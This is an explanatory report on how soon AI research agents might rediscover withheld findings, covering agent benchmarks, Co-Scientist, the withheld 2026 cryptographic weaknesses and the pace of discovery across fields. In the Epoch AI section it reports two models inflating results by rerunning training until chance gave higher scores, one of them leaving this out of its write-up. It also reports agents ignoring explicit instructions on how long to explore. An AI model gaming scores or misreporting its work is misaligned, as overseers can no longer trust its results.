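| How do recurrent neural networks represent time and balance the demands on their memory? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |

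The first two questions reveal much of their answers. An agent asked whether a program forms plans knows to look for plans. "Low-rank structure" names the pattern reported in the hidden paper, in which a model's outputs in one context can be estimated from its outputs in others. The question about recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, names only a topic, and Station did worst on it. The researchers give another reason for that low score. The agents had to train their own networks for this task and drifted towards improving memory performance, which was easy to measure. Three tasks are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

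The other systems received the same revealing question and recovered far less, so the question was not enough by itself. They also used the same models or closely related ones, so Station's advantage must come largely from how it organises the work. When the researchers removed the supervisor and the regular reviews, Station's score on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. A holder who tests one agent system and sees it fail therefore learns little about what the same model could do in a better system.

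Station's agents recovered basic observations more reliably than the explanations built on them. In the planning task, they usually found where the program represented its future moves, but they missed that it planned in both directions.

### Goals without a research question

A tester can reveal less by giving the agent a goal instead of a question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The hidden finding was a recent method for training language models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing this method, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

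The score was the agent's improvement as a share of the human method's improvement. Sol scored 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered its score to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats.

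Scoring by improvement suits restricted findings because it gives credit for any method that works. But Epoch AI's test covered only one goal and two models, and agents do better on easier goals. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents without internet access to cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 closed far more of this gap than the other models, although no agent produced a fundamentally new method. If a restricted finding is a clever combination of public techniques, agents may be closer to reaching it than Epoch AI's test suggests.

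### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested AI agents on the research questions behind two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other sought a way to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables can handle. The papers' authors supplied the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

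Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for graphics processors, and full web access. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the graders gave their papers 2 out of 6 ("reject") and 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software, later tried one of the questions and failed in similar ways.

Both agents failed despite starting with hypotheses like the human authors' own first ideas. They tested these on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and gave up quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget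 unspent.

These look more like failures of persistence and judgement than of imagination. As with replication, a determined operator might correct some of them by telling the agent to keep going. Agents recovered more in Station, where a supervisor enforced persistence. However, the agents in this study ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, and did not change direction when AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws.

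The grades measure whether a paper deserves publication, which is a stricter test than rediscovery, because a badly written paper with the right answer would still be a rediscovery. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents did not substantively answer either question, so more lenient grading would not have turned these failures into rediscoveries.

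### When AI systems matched unpublished work

The best-known success comes from microbiology. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. They found that the elements take tails from various viruses and use them to enter new hosts. In 2024, before the team published this finding, Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language models propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system returned five explanations within two days and ranked the team's explanation first.

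The system had probably not seen the result. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team had withheld it because of a pending patent. The main dispute is about how much help the system received. Google's researchers write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system had "only minimal background information". Horizons describes that information as the research question, an introduction and a list of references. An introduction by someone who knows the result can easily lead a reader towards it without stating it.

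The references also contained much of the solution. One was the team's own 2023 paper, which showed that these elements take tails from viruses. The researchers then thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that the elements could also pick up loose tails outside cells. Critics concluded that Co-Scientist had combined information it already had. One suggestion was that Co-Scientist succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back.

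This objection weakens the claim that the system was creative, but it matters less for predicting rediscovery. Anyone else working on the problem could have read the 2023 paper, and the team that wrote it had not immediately seen the answer. People also often make discoveries by combining published facts. An agent that ignores a mistaken assumption shared by the experts could be especially good at finding things they have missed. A similar assumption, that public-key methods were impossible, kept GCHQ's cryptographers from looking for them.

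The question's wording and the introduction are better reasons for doubt, because an outsider would have had neither. A fairer test would have given Co-Scientist only the public papers, or a question from a microbiologist who did not know the answer.

Comparing two days with a decade is also misleading, because the human team identified the puzzle and then proved its explanation in the laboratory, while Co-Scientist supplied an untested hypothesis. Still, a correct hypothesis at the top of a short list could save a capable laboratory years of work. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that some of the five hypotheses also opened new lines of research for the team.

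One success cannot show how often the system would succeed, and few people would have heard about the result if Co-Scientist had ranked the right answer ninth. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper".

Kosmos, a system that Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues presented in 2025, combines literature searches with data analysis. An operator gives it a dataset and a broad goal. Its developers reported seven discoveries, three of which reproduced findings in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed during its run. The underlying language models could still have been trained on a preprint. The datasets were also a substantial hint, because people usually collect data with a question in mind. The developers chose which discoveries to present, so three matches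 out of seven is not a success rate.

### Keeping the answer out

Leakage occurs when an AI system gets the answer from its training data, a search or hints in the task. It makes agents look better at rediscovery than they are, so a forecaster who relied on the inflated scores would expect agents to rediscover a truly secret finding sooner than they would.

Turning off web access stops a model from searching but does not remove what it learned in training. The planning paper that Station's agents partly rediscovered appeared at a 2025 conference, about a year before the release of GPT-5.5, so the models' training data may have included it. The other research systems scored low on the same task, which is evidence against simple recall, because models that remembered the paper could have used it in those systems too. A partial memory might still have helped Station's agents choose between directions.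 Stephen Chung, one of the two researchers behind the Station study, was also an author of the planning paper, so he knew the answer well when he helped design the task.

The most common remedy is to use findings published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Wang and colleagues used cutoffs to check their own results for leakage. In one agent system, GPT-5 averaged 44 on papers from before its cutoff and 30 on later ones, but the older papers supplied most of the easy tasks. If we compare tasks of similar difficulty, the gap shrinks to about 7 points, and for the smaller model o4-mini it disappears. With only 30 tasks, a gap of 7 points could be chance, so we can't tell from these results whether leakage occurred. Cutoff dates are also approximate, and a result may circulate in talks or preprints long before publication.

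A test based on training cutoffs goes out of date with each new model. While Epoch AI was finishing its work, developers released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the hidden paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. It did not mention the source, but it had searched the supplied code for the method's abbreviation. Epoch AI detected the leak only because it read the record of Astra's work.

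These informed attempts still fell short of the original result, as did one in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. If an agent can't make a method work after reading about it, its failure without the paper does not show that it lacked the idea. Giving a second copy of the agent the answer is a useful check in any blind test, because it separates difficulty in finding the idea from difficulty in carrying it out.

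Station's researchers also ran two tasks with no hidden paper and later compared the output with papers released after the models' cutoffs. One task concerned subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait, such as a fondness for cats, to another through unrelated training data, such as lists of numbers. The agents found that the transfer was strongest at an intermediate value of a setting that limits how much the second model can change. A human team independently reported the same pattern. In the other task, the agents reduced visual errors in a model by weakening its last two layers, which resembled a new result from human researchers.

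Nobody had chosen the answers in advance, so nobody could have worded the tasks to fit them. But the tasks did contain hints. The subliminal learning task included a suggestion to test how sensitive the effect was to such settings, and the other included the question of which parts of the model caused the errors. The researchers also picked out promising findings before looking for human counterparts, so we can't tell how many of the agents' findings had none.

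Sealed results, which nobody has published, give much better protection. Even an agent with full web access, as in the tests on the two conference papers, can't look up the answer. But each sealed result works only until it is published. The paper on personas is now public, so future models may learn its contents. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers plan to repeat these tests regularly, which will require new unpublished papers and authors willing to spend days grading.

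Developers could also train a model only on text from before a discovery. This would allow tests on historical findings for which we know how long human rediscovery took. For example, a model whose training text ended in 1969 could try to find public-key cryptography, which outsiders found about six years after GCHQ. Researchers could reuse the same model to test every later discovery it might reach.

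The main problem is that much less text survives from earlier periods, so the model would be weaker than a modern one, and its failure would be little evidence about what current agents can do. Modern introductions to old books and misdated documents can also expose the model to later knowledge. The choice of question remains a problem too, because asking the model whether two people can exchange coded messages without sharing a secret key would reveal what seems to have been the hardest part of the discovery.

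### Which tests come closest to a restricted finding?

The six sets of tests differ both in what the agent received and in how well they kept the answer out:

| Test | Hidden findings | Starting point | Protection against leakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench | 30, published | Question, datasets and evaluation criteria | Checks of the agents' records and of publication dates | Best average 46.7 out of 100 |
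| Station | 3, published | Question and experimental set-up | No web access | 62.7% recovered |
| Epoch AI | 1, published | Goal and existing method | Training cutoff and no web access | 15% of the human gain for one model, none for the other |
| Conference submissions | 2, unpublished | Question and the open web | Results not yet public | Both papers rejected |
| Co-Scientist | 1, unpublished | Question, introduction and references | Result not yet public | Top hypothesis matched |
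| Kosmos | 3, in preprints or unpublished | Goal and dataset | Papers not opened during the run | Reported as reproduced |

The tests on unpublished results most closely resemble rediscovering a withheld finding, because a few people have the answer and nobody else can look it up. The two conference submissions and the Co-Scientist case are three such tests, plus however many of Kosmos's matches came from unpublished manuscripts. Other tests may have gone unreported, especially inside AI companies.

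Three trials can hardly support a forecast. They are not comparable, since they used different models, fields and standards of success. Even if they were, one success in three would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval).

In all three, someone who knew the answer also supplied the question. A closer test would give an agent the public literature and see whether it came up with both the question and the answer. No published trial appears to have done this with a sealed finding.

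*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose research questions. It gave six models seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026 and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments. Other AI systems carried out and judged the experiments. Of 415 proposals, the judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those, or 18% of all proposals, also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced about two-thirds of those 73. AI judges may have different tastes from human experts, and the study did not test whether the agents would arrive at any particular finding.

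The holder of a restricted finding could easily adapt this design by giving several current models the public papers that the finding builds on, asking for many follow-up experiments, and checking whether any would lead to the finding. Kanke found that 44% of the proposals matched experiments on lists of obvious next steps that models had written after reading only the original paper. If the dangerous experiment appears on such a list, the holder should assume that outsiders can get the research question from a model, and that only the difficulty of the work still protects the finding. Its absence is weak evidence of safety, because a better model or a differently worded request might still produce it. The holder should compare the lists with the finding privately, since asking an outside company's model to do it would disclose the finding.

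## Do different AI systems arrive at the same findings?

Suppose a company's unreleased AI model makes a dangerous discovery, and the company keeps it secret. How soon someone else makes the same discovery depends partly on whether other companies' models would find it too. Competing models learn from much the same papers, books and code, so they may notice the same things. If they do, a rival with an equally capable model will probably match the discovery soon. But similar models would also tend to miss the same things, so if nine systems were already searching for a result, adding a tenth would do little to raise the chance of finding it.

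### The withheld cryptographic findings of 2026

In the joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Both companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

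The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Even on that schedule, the weaknesses have to stay secret for some months, and for longer to protect organisations that switch more slowly.

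*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports private talks between the Trump administration and the leading AI companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly called for a faster switch to the new standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies supported the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

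The best evidence for the dates is a *New York Times* report of 7 December that relied on unnamed sources. According to Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026), the report said that Anthropic had known of one weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, says OpenAI "largely" reproduced it. If Anthropic made the discovery in October, OpenAI replicated it between one and 60 days later. Neither company has confirmed this.

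### Did OpenAI know what to look for?

The public accounts do not show whether this was a rediscovery. Caputo and colleagues write that the two companies "independently discovered" the weaknesses, which is a stronger claim than the companies' own wording. Two teams can work separately even if one has heard about the other's result. The word "replicate" suggests that OpenAI knew of Anthropic's finding, but journalists also use it for any repeat of a result.

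OpenAI's researchers may have known nothing about Anthropic's work, heard only that Anthropic had found something, or been told where the weakness was. In the second case, their task was closer to rediscovering a redacted finding. VandeHei writes that the secret held for months, which is some evidence against a leak. But both companies were talking to the same government agencies, so a hint could have passed between them unintentionally.

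The government's response may have been a hint. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays an earlier *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies, some weeks before December, to halt this research. A company that receives such a request learns that the work is promising, much as Flerov did from the missing physics papers. Nobody has published whether OpenAI received the request before or after making its discovery. If it was before, the gap is weaker evidence of how quickly an uninformed rival would have succeeded.

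Even without a hint, each company was probably using its strongest new model to look for weaknesses in the same few systems, since both describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release as a normal precaution. People had studied those systems for decades without publicly reporting this weakness, so two discoveries within about two months suggest that both companies' models became capable of finding it at around the same time.

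Two models that work very differently could both find the weakness once they were good enough at mathematics. In that case, whoever holds the restricted finding should expect any company to discover it soon after reaching the same level of ability. But if the discovery depended on a quirk of training that the two models share, a differently trained model might miss it even if it were just as capable.

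### Would a pause delay rediscovery?

According to Faisal, the NSA also asked the companies to limit any further cryptography research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei likewise reports that the administration requested a pause, but it is unclear whether every company complied. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say, when asked, whether it had made the request. In a statement that Tangermann quotes, the agency denied "slowing down advances in technology" and said it was working with the companies on defence and further research.

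Tangermann cites a Reuters report that the NSA is also considering broader restrictions, including security clearances for employees. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay in one place, so slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making them. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument in their defence and add that labs outside the United States also do research. Both companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the argument does not depend on their motives. A pause binds only those who agree to it, and it stops them from finding more weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

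How much time a pause would gain depends on how far behind the other labs are. The coincidence between Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings is evidence about two companies with leading models, but much weaker evidence about a lab whose best model is six months or a year behind, because that model may not be able to make the discovery. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strong against an indefinite pause and weaker against one that lasts only until defenders have switched standards.

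Apart from any effect on rediscovery, a pause could also reduce the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. If fewer people worked on the problem, spies would have fewer targets and less to steal.

### Two proofs in one day

Open mathematics offers cases with more exact dates. On 23 July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Amit Sahai of UCLA posted a proof about unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and 18 minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that both papers credit the same AI model with finding the central idea.

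Both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, so this is not a case of two different systems agreeing. They also got the question at the same time, from the same talk. The three hours are the time between the postings rather than the discoveries, and depend partly on how quickly each team wrote up its proof.

The case is more informative about how many people could repeat a discovery made with a widely available model. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* reports that the teams took different approaches, but the model gave both the central idea. If an ordinary user reaches a dangerous result with such a model, whoever holds it should assume that anyone who asks the same question might get the same answer. Kernel developers have already seen something similar with duplicate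 reports of software flaws.

Clear cases of two companies' systems independently solving the same open problem are harder to find, partly because the problem is no longer open once one company publishes a solution. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its unreleased Astra model, including solutions to three of Paul Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine. A rival whose system later solved one of these problems would struggle to show that it had not seen OpenAI's answer.

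Published proofs also help people solve other problems. Quanta describes an earlier AI result that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, people had used related techniques to solve other important problems. Two systems that succeed after such a proof is published may have little in common except that both could use the new technique.

### Do different models propose the same research?

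Counting finished discoveries leaves out the many ideas that nobody pursues. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) instead examined 219,655 research proposals from AI systems in 155 areas of science. They paired five language models with five agent frameworks, which organise a model's work in different ways. Some frameworks had the model criticise and revise its own ideas, while others had several agents debate or compete.

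Each run started from five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Most of the frameworks could also search for other papers, but only those available when the starting papers came out. All the frameworks included instructions to produce new ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before".

Tang and Yang used another language model to turn each idea into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The distance between two ideas with vectors **a** and **b** is

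1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The distance between two ideas' vectors is zero if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Averaging it over all pairs of ideas in a research area measures how varied the ideas are. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less varied.

Using a different model helped only a little:

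| Texts compared within a research area | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Two ideas from the same model | 0.550 |
| Two ideas from different models | 0.570 |
| Two human papers | 0.599 |

The single-model figure is the mean of Tang and Yang's results for the five models. Switching models closed about two-fifths of the gap between one model and the human papers. Using different agent frameworks gave an average distance of 0.572, so that did not close the gap either.

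The average distance is a poor measure of how often the models proposed the same study, because duplicates are a small share of all pairs. If 1% of pairs were identical and the rest were 0.6 apart, the average would fall only from 0.600 to 0.594. Similar styles or topics could lower the average much further without any duplicates. The design also made some similarity likely, because the agents produced about 19 ideas from each set of five papers.

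For the holder of a restricted finding, Tang and Yang's more useful result is that only 10.5% of the AI ideas asked a question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. In computer science, mathematics, physics and chemistry, the agents almost always kept an existing question. Several companies' agents may well pursue the question behind a restricted finding if it is already in the public literature, but they may all overlook it if it is new.

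The AI ideas also covered a smaller share of the most common topics in the following year's papers than human follow-up papers did (28.5% compared with 36.5%). A list of what people are likely to study next is therefore an imperfect guide to what agents will study.

AI ideas were narrower in range than human papers in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Since the withheld weaknesses are mathematical, Tang and Yang's overall result is poor evidence about why two companies both found them. Four of the five models were fairly small, and none was as capable as the best models of late 2026. The strongest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of ideas, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for human papers in the same areas. One model is too little evidence to show that greater ability reduces variety, but the result gives no reason to expect better models to have more varied ideas.

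### Do they miss the same things?

If AI systems tend to fail on the same problems, several rival systems would be little more likely than one to rediscover a secret, which would help whoever holds it. The competition First Proof gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have already solved. Nature reports that all four entrants in its second round failed to solve the same three problems. OpenAI's and UCLA's systems ran on ChatGPT, while Princeton's ran mainly on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Johannes Schmitt, of the fourth team, from ETH, said that in some cases the systems lacked one critical and unexpected idea that the human solution used to close the last gap.

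If four systems all fail on the same three problems, they might share a blind spot, or the problems might simply be hard. Suppose the systems succeed or fail independently. If each has a 50% chance of solving a problem, all four will fail about 6% of the time (0.5^4). If each has a 10% chance, all four will fail about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Three shared failures would therefore be surprising if the problems were moderately difficult, but not if they were very difficult.

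Shared mistakes are more revealing. In FIRE-Bench's test on racial bias, all four agents left clues to patients' race in the medical notes, although they ran on models from more than one company. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on one of the unpublished conference questions in much the same ways as the agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. These errors seem to come from shared habits of planning and judgement, since the models had the technical ability to take the correct steps. Better instructions might correct such habits, so the habits are a weaker barrier to rediscovery than difficult mathematics.

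The overlap is incomplete, since some systems succeeded where others had failed in both *PAPERBENCHX* and Echo's search for software flaws. A holder therefore cannot conclude from one model's failure that every model will fail. Because the systems still partly overlap, ten failures are also less reassuring than they would be if the systems were independent.

### How much can one withheld case support?

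If OpenAI's discovery was independent and came 30 days after Anthropic's, the middle of the reported range, then this one gap is consistent with a true average lag of anywhere from about 8 days to 3.2 years (95% confidence interval, assuming a constant hazard rate). The case would then be good evidence against an average lag of several decades, but a holder could not use it to judge whether to expect weeks or years.

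Even that conclusion assumes that we would have heard about the case if nobody had repeated the discovery. The match may be part of the reason it became public. At a rate of 2.5% a year, similar to Clancy's estimate for ordinary scientific ideas, a given finding has only about a 0.4% chance of a second discoverer within 60 days. But if AI companies held 100 such findings, the chance of at least one match would be

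1 − 0.996^100 ≈ 0.33.

Outsiders do not know how many other findings the companies are withholding, so they cannot tell how strongly one quick match suggests that rediscovery is fast. The match would be strong evidence if it involved the companies' only secret, but unsurprising if they had 100.

The US government is better placed to find out. At least three companies have reported their progress in this area to the NSA, which could count the findings that only one company has made and record when another company reports the same one. It would also need to record what the second company knew beforehand. These records would have their own biases, because companies might not report everything, but they would include the unmatched findings that press reports leave out.

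A company can get an early estimate of when others will rediscover its secret finding by giving its older and publicly available models the underlying question and checking how often they answer it correctly. If a public model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the finding is already within reach of anyone who can pay for a few hundred attempts and recognise a correct answer. If only the newest unreleased model succeeds, the best estimate of the lag is roughly the time rivals will take to build an equally capable model. The reported gap between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests the closest rival could do this in less than two months.

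## In which fields would AI reach restricted findings first?

AI systems will probably reach restricted findings first in fields where a computer can check an answer quickly, such as software security and much of mathematics. In laboratory science, somebody has to grow the cells or make the material, which takes about as long for an AI system as for a person. Public records of discovery in 2026 mostly fit this pattern, although one kind of work that computers check easily has hardly sped up.

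### Where discoveries are coming faster

In August 2026, Cunningham and Rush of METR, an AI evaluation group, collected every public series of discoveries they could find and looked for a change in slope around the start of 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports a sharp rise in discoveries of software flaws, some rise in mathematics and no clear rise in improvements to algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

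The last column below converts METR's part-year counts of disclosed flaws to a full year:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR links 15 of the 36 curl flaws and at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws to AI, but only 11% of the Firefox flaws and about 1% of the Microsoft flaws. The true shares may be higher, since people who find flaws don't have to say they used AI.

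Faster discovery usually means faster rediscovery, because everyone is searching the same code. Suppose an undisclosed OpenSSL flaw used to have a 5% chance per year of being found again. Eleven times as much effective searching would raise that to 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%. The increase would be smaller for a severe flaw, because disclosures of severe flaws have generally grown less than those of minor ones, according to METR.

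The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so attacks may catch up.

The evidence from mathematics is harder to interpret. Researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics to the main preprint server in July 2026, almost twice as many as in January, but a paper may contain little that is new. Lists of open problems are a stricter measure. Mathematicians settled 13 problems on a well-known list by Ben Green between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By METR's count in August, mathematicians and AI systems had fully or partly settled three more in 2026. At the old rate, there would be about a 13% chance of settling three or more in eight months, so the list alone is weak evidence of a speed-up.

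METR also quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that a simple request can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. Even so, people with no training in a field may now be able to get results they could not have found themselves.

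Algorithms are the exception. METR looked at seven long-running efforts to improve them and saw no clear change. Programmers have improved the chess program Stockfish by around 50 rating points a year since 2013. METR found only one contribution to Stockfish credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. AI systems have made five recorded improvements in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, but these account for little of the total progress.

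### Why might the fields differ?

METR offers four possible explanations. People may have spent more looking for software flaws. Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million of free use of one model for finding and fixing such flaws. Language models may also be better suited to some fields than others, companies may disclose less in some fields, and some records may be too poor to show a change.

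Incomplete disclosure is the explanation that should worry forecasters most. A company that finds a cheaper way to train or run its models has a commercial reason to keep the method private. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both announced that AI helped make their own models more efficient, and METR thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are making other discoveries without disclosing them. Anthropic has also limited how much its Fable 5 model will help customers develop leading language models, which keeps outsiders from making some of these discoveries. Several companies could each have the same unpublished improvement without any change in the public record.

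The fields also differ in what counts as a success. Software maintainers count every valid flaw, however minor, while a contest entry counts only if it beats the existing record. Many people have spent years trying to beat these records, while most programs still contain plenty of flaws that nobody has looked for. Someone who holds a restricted finding should therefore ask whether it is more like one flaw among many or a record that experts have long been trying to beat.

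### The cost of checking an answer

Stockfish's developers can test each change automatically by having the program play thousands of games, yet its progress has not accelerated. Easy checking is therefore not enough to make discovery accelerate, though it may still be necessary. We cannot tell from METR's series whether it is necessary, because they mostly come from problems where checking is easy.

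A simple calculation shows why the cost should matter. Suppose an AI system spends *g* on producing each candidate answer, somebody spends *c* on checking it, and each candidate has a probability *q* of being right. The average cost of reaching a correct answer is

(*g* + *c*) / *q*.

Suppose each candidate costs $1 to generate (*g*) and has a 1% chance of being correct (*q*). If a computer can check each candidate for 10 cents, a correct answer costs $110 on average. If each check requires a $10,000 experiment, a correct answer costs about $1 million. Making candidates ten times cheaper to generate would cut the first figure to $20 but take only $90 off the second.

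AI can still save a laboratory a lot of money by raising *q*. If one candidate in ten were right, the million dollars would fall to about $100,000. Google DeepMind gives the example of Gary Peltz at Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to prove that the system chooses better than an expert, but the example shows how AI could speed up a field without changing the experiments themselves.

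Experiments limit the time saved as well. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin did in hours what usually takes a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. If such work takes six months of a two-year project and experiments take the rest, the project would still take 18 months even if AI did its part instantly. A mathematical project that was 95% thinking and 5% checking could finish in a twentieth of the time if AI likewise did the thinking instantly.

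Some research done on computers also lacks a quick test. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) contrasts physics with mathematics, where an agent can use proof assistants, programs that check whether a proof is valid, to find its mistakes and try again. Physicists have no equivalent for analysing experimental data, and checking an agent's analysis can be as hard as writing it by hand. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that physical tests are slow and incomplete, and that their results also need interpretation.

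The holder of a restricted finding should therefore ask how someone would check it, because its field can be a misleading guide to how soon AI could reach it. For example, the weakness in biosecurity screening that Microsoft kept quiet concerned biology, but researchers could investigate it on a computer.

### Skills that papers leave out

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who say that such knowledge may be impossible to put into words, so documents and computer files cannot fully pass it on.

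MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit skills are crucial to making a bomb, drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and the memories of weapons designers. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

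MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A later generation could read the old papers but would have to recover the skills, which would be more like reinventing the bomb than copying it. If they are right, even a published result can take a long time to reproduce.

The argument has weaknesses. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment lacked these skills but still produced a credible design, though only on paper. Later nuclear programmes may have been slow because they lacked materials or money rather than skill. The designers' memories are also imperfect evidence, because experts have a motive to believe they are hard to replace.

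Tacit knowledge can also be written down. Google DeepMind says scientists now write "skills", short text files that tell an agent how to carry out a task as an experienced researcher would. Language models also seem to have absorbed a lot of practical advice already. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall in 2025.

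Answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a mid-2025 trial in which the non-profit group Active Site tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks, minimal instructions and all the materials for three core tasks in molecular biology. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and let the rest use language models too. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group that could also use language models.

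Those percentages represent five and four people. With so few successes, the true rate for novices using language models could be from about 1% to 13% (95% confidence interval), so the trial rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one. The models are also more than a year old. Most people likely to rediscover a restricted biological finding would not be novices, and a trained laboratory worker might know much better what to ask.

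### Two laboratories and one influenza result

The rediscovery lag can be short even when the experiments are difficult. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately found that H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals, and both had submitted papers by that autumn. Virologists had wondered about this for years, and the US National Institutes of Health funded both teams, so the result was sought after and rivals were already working on it.

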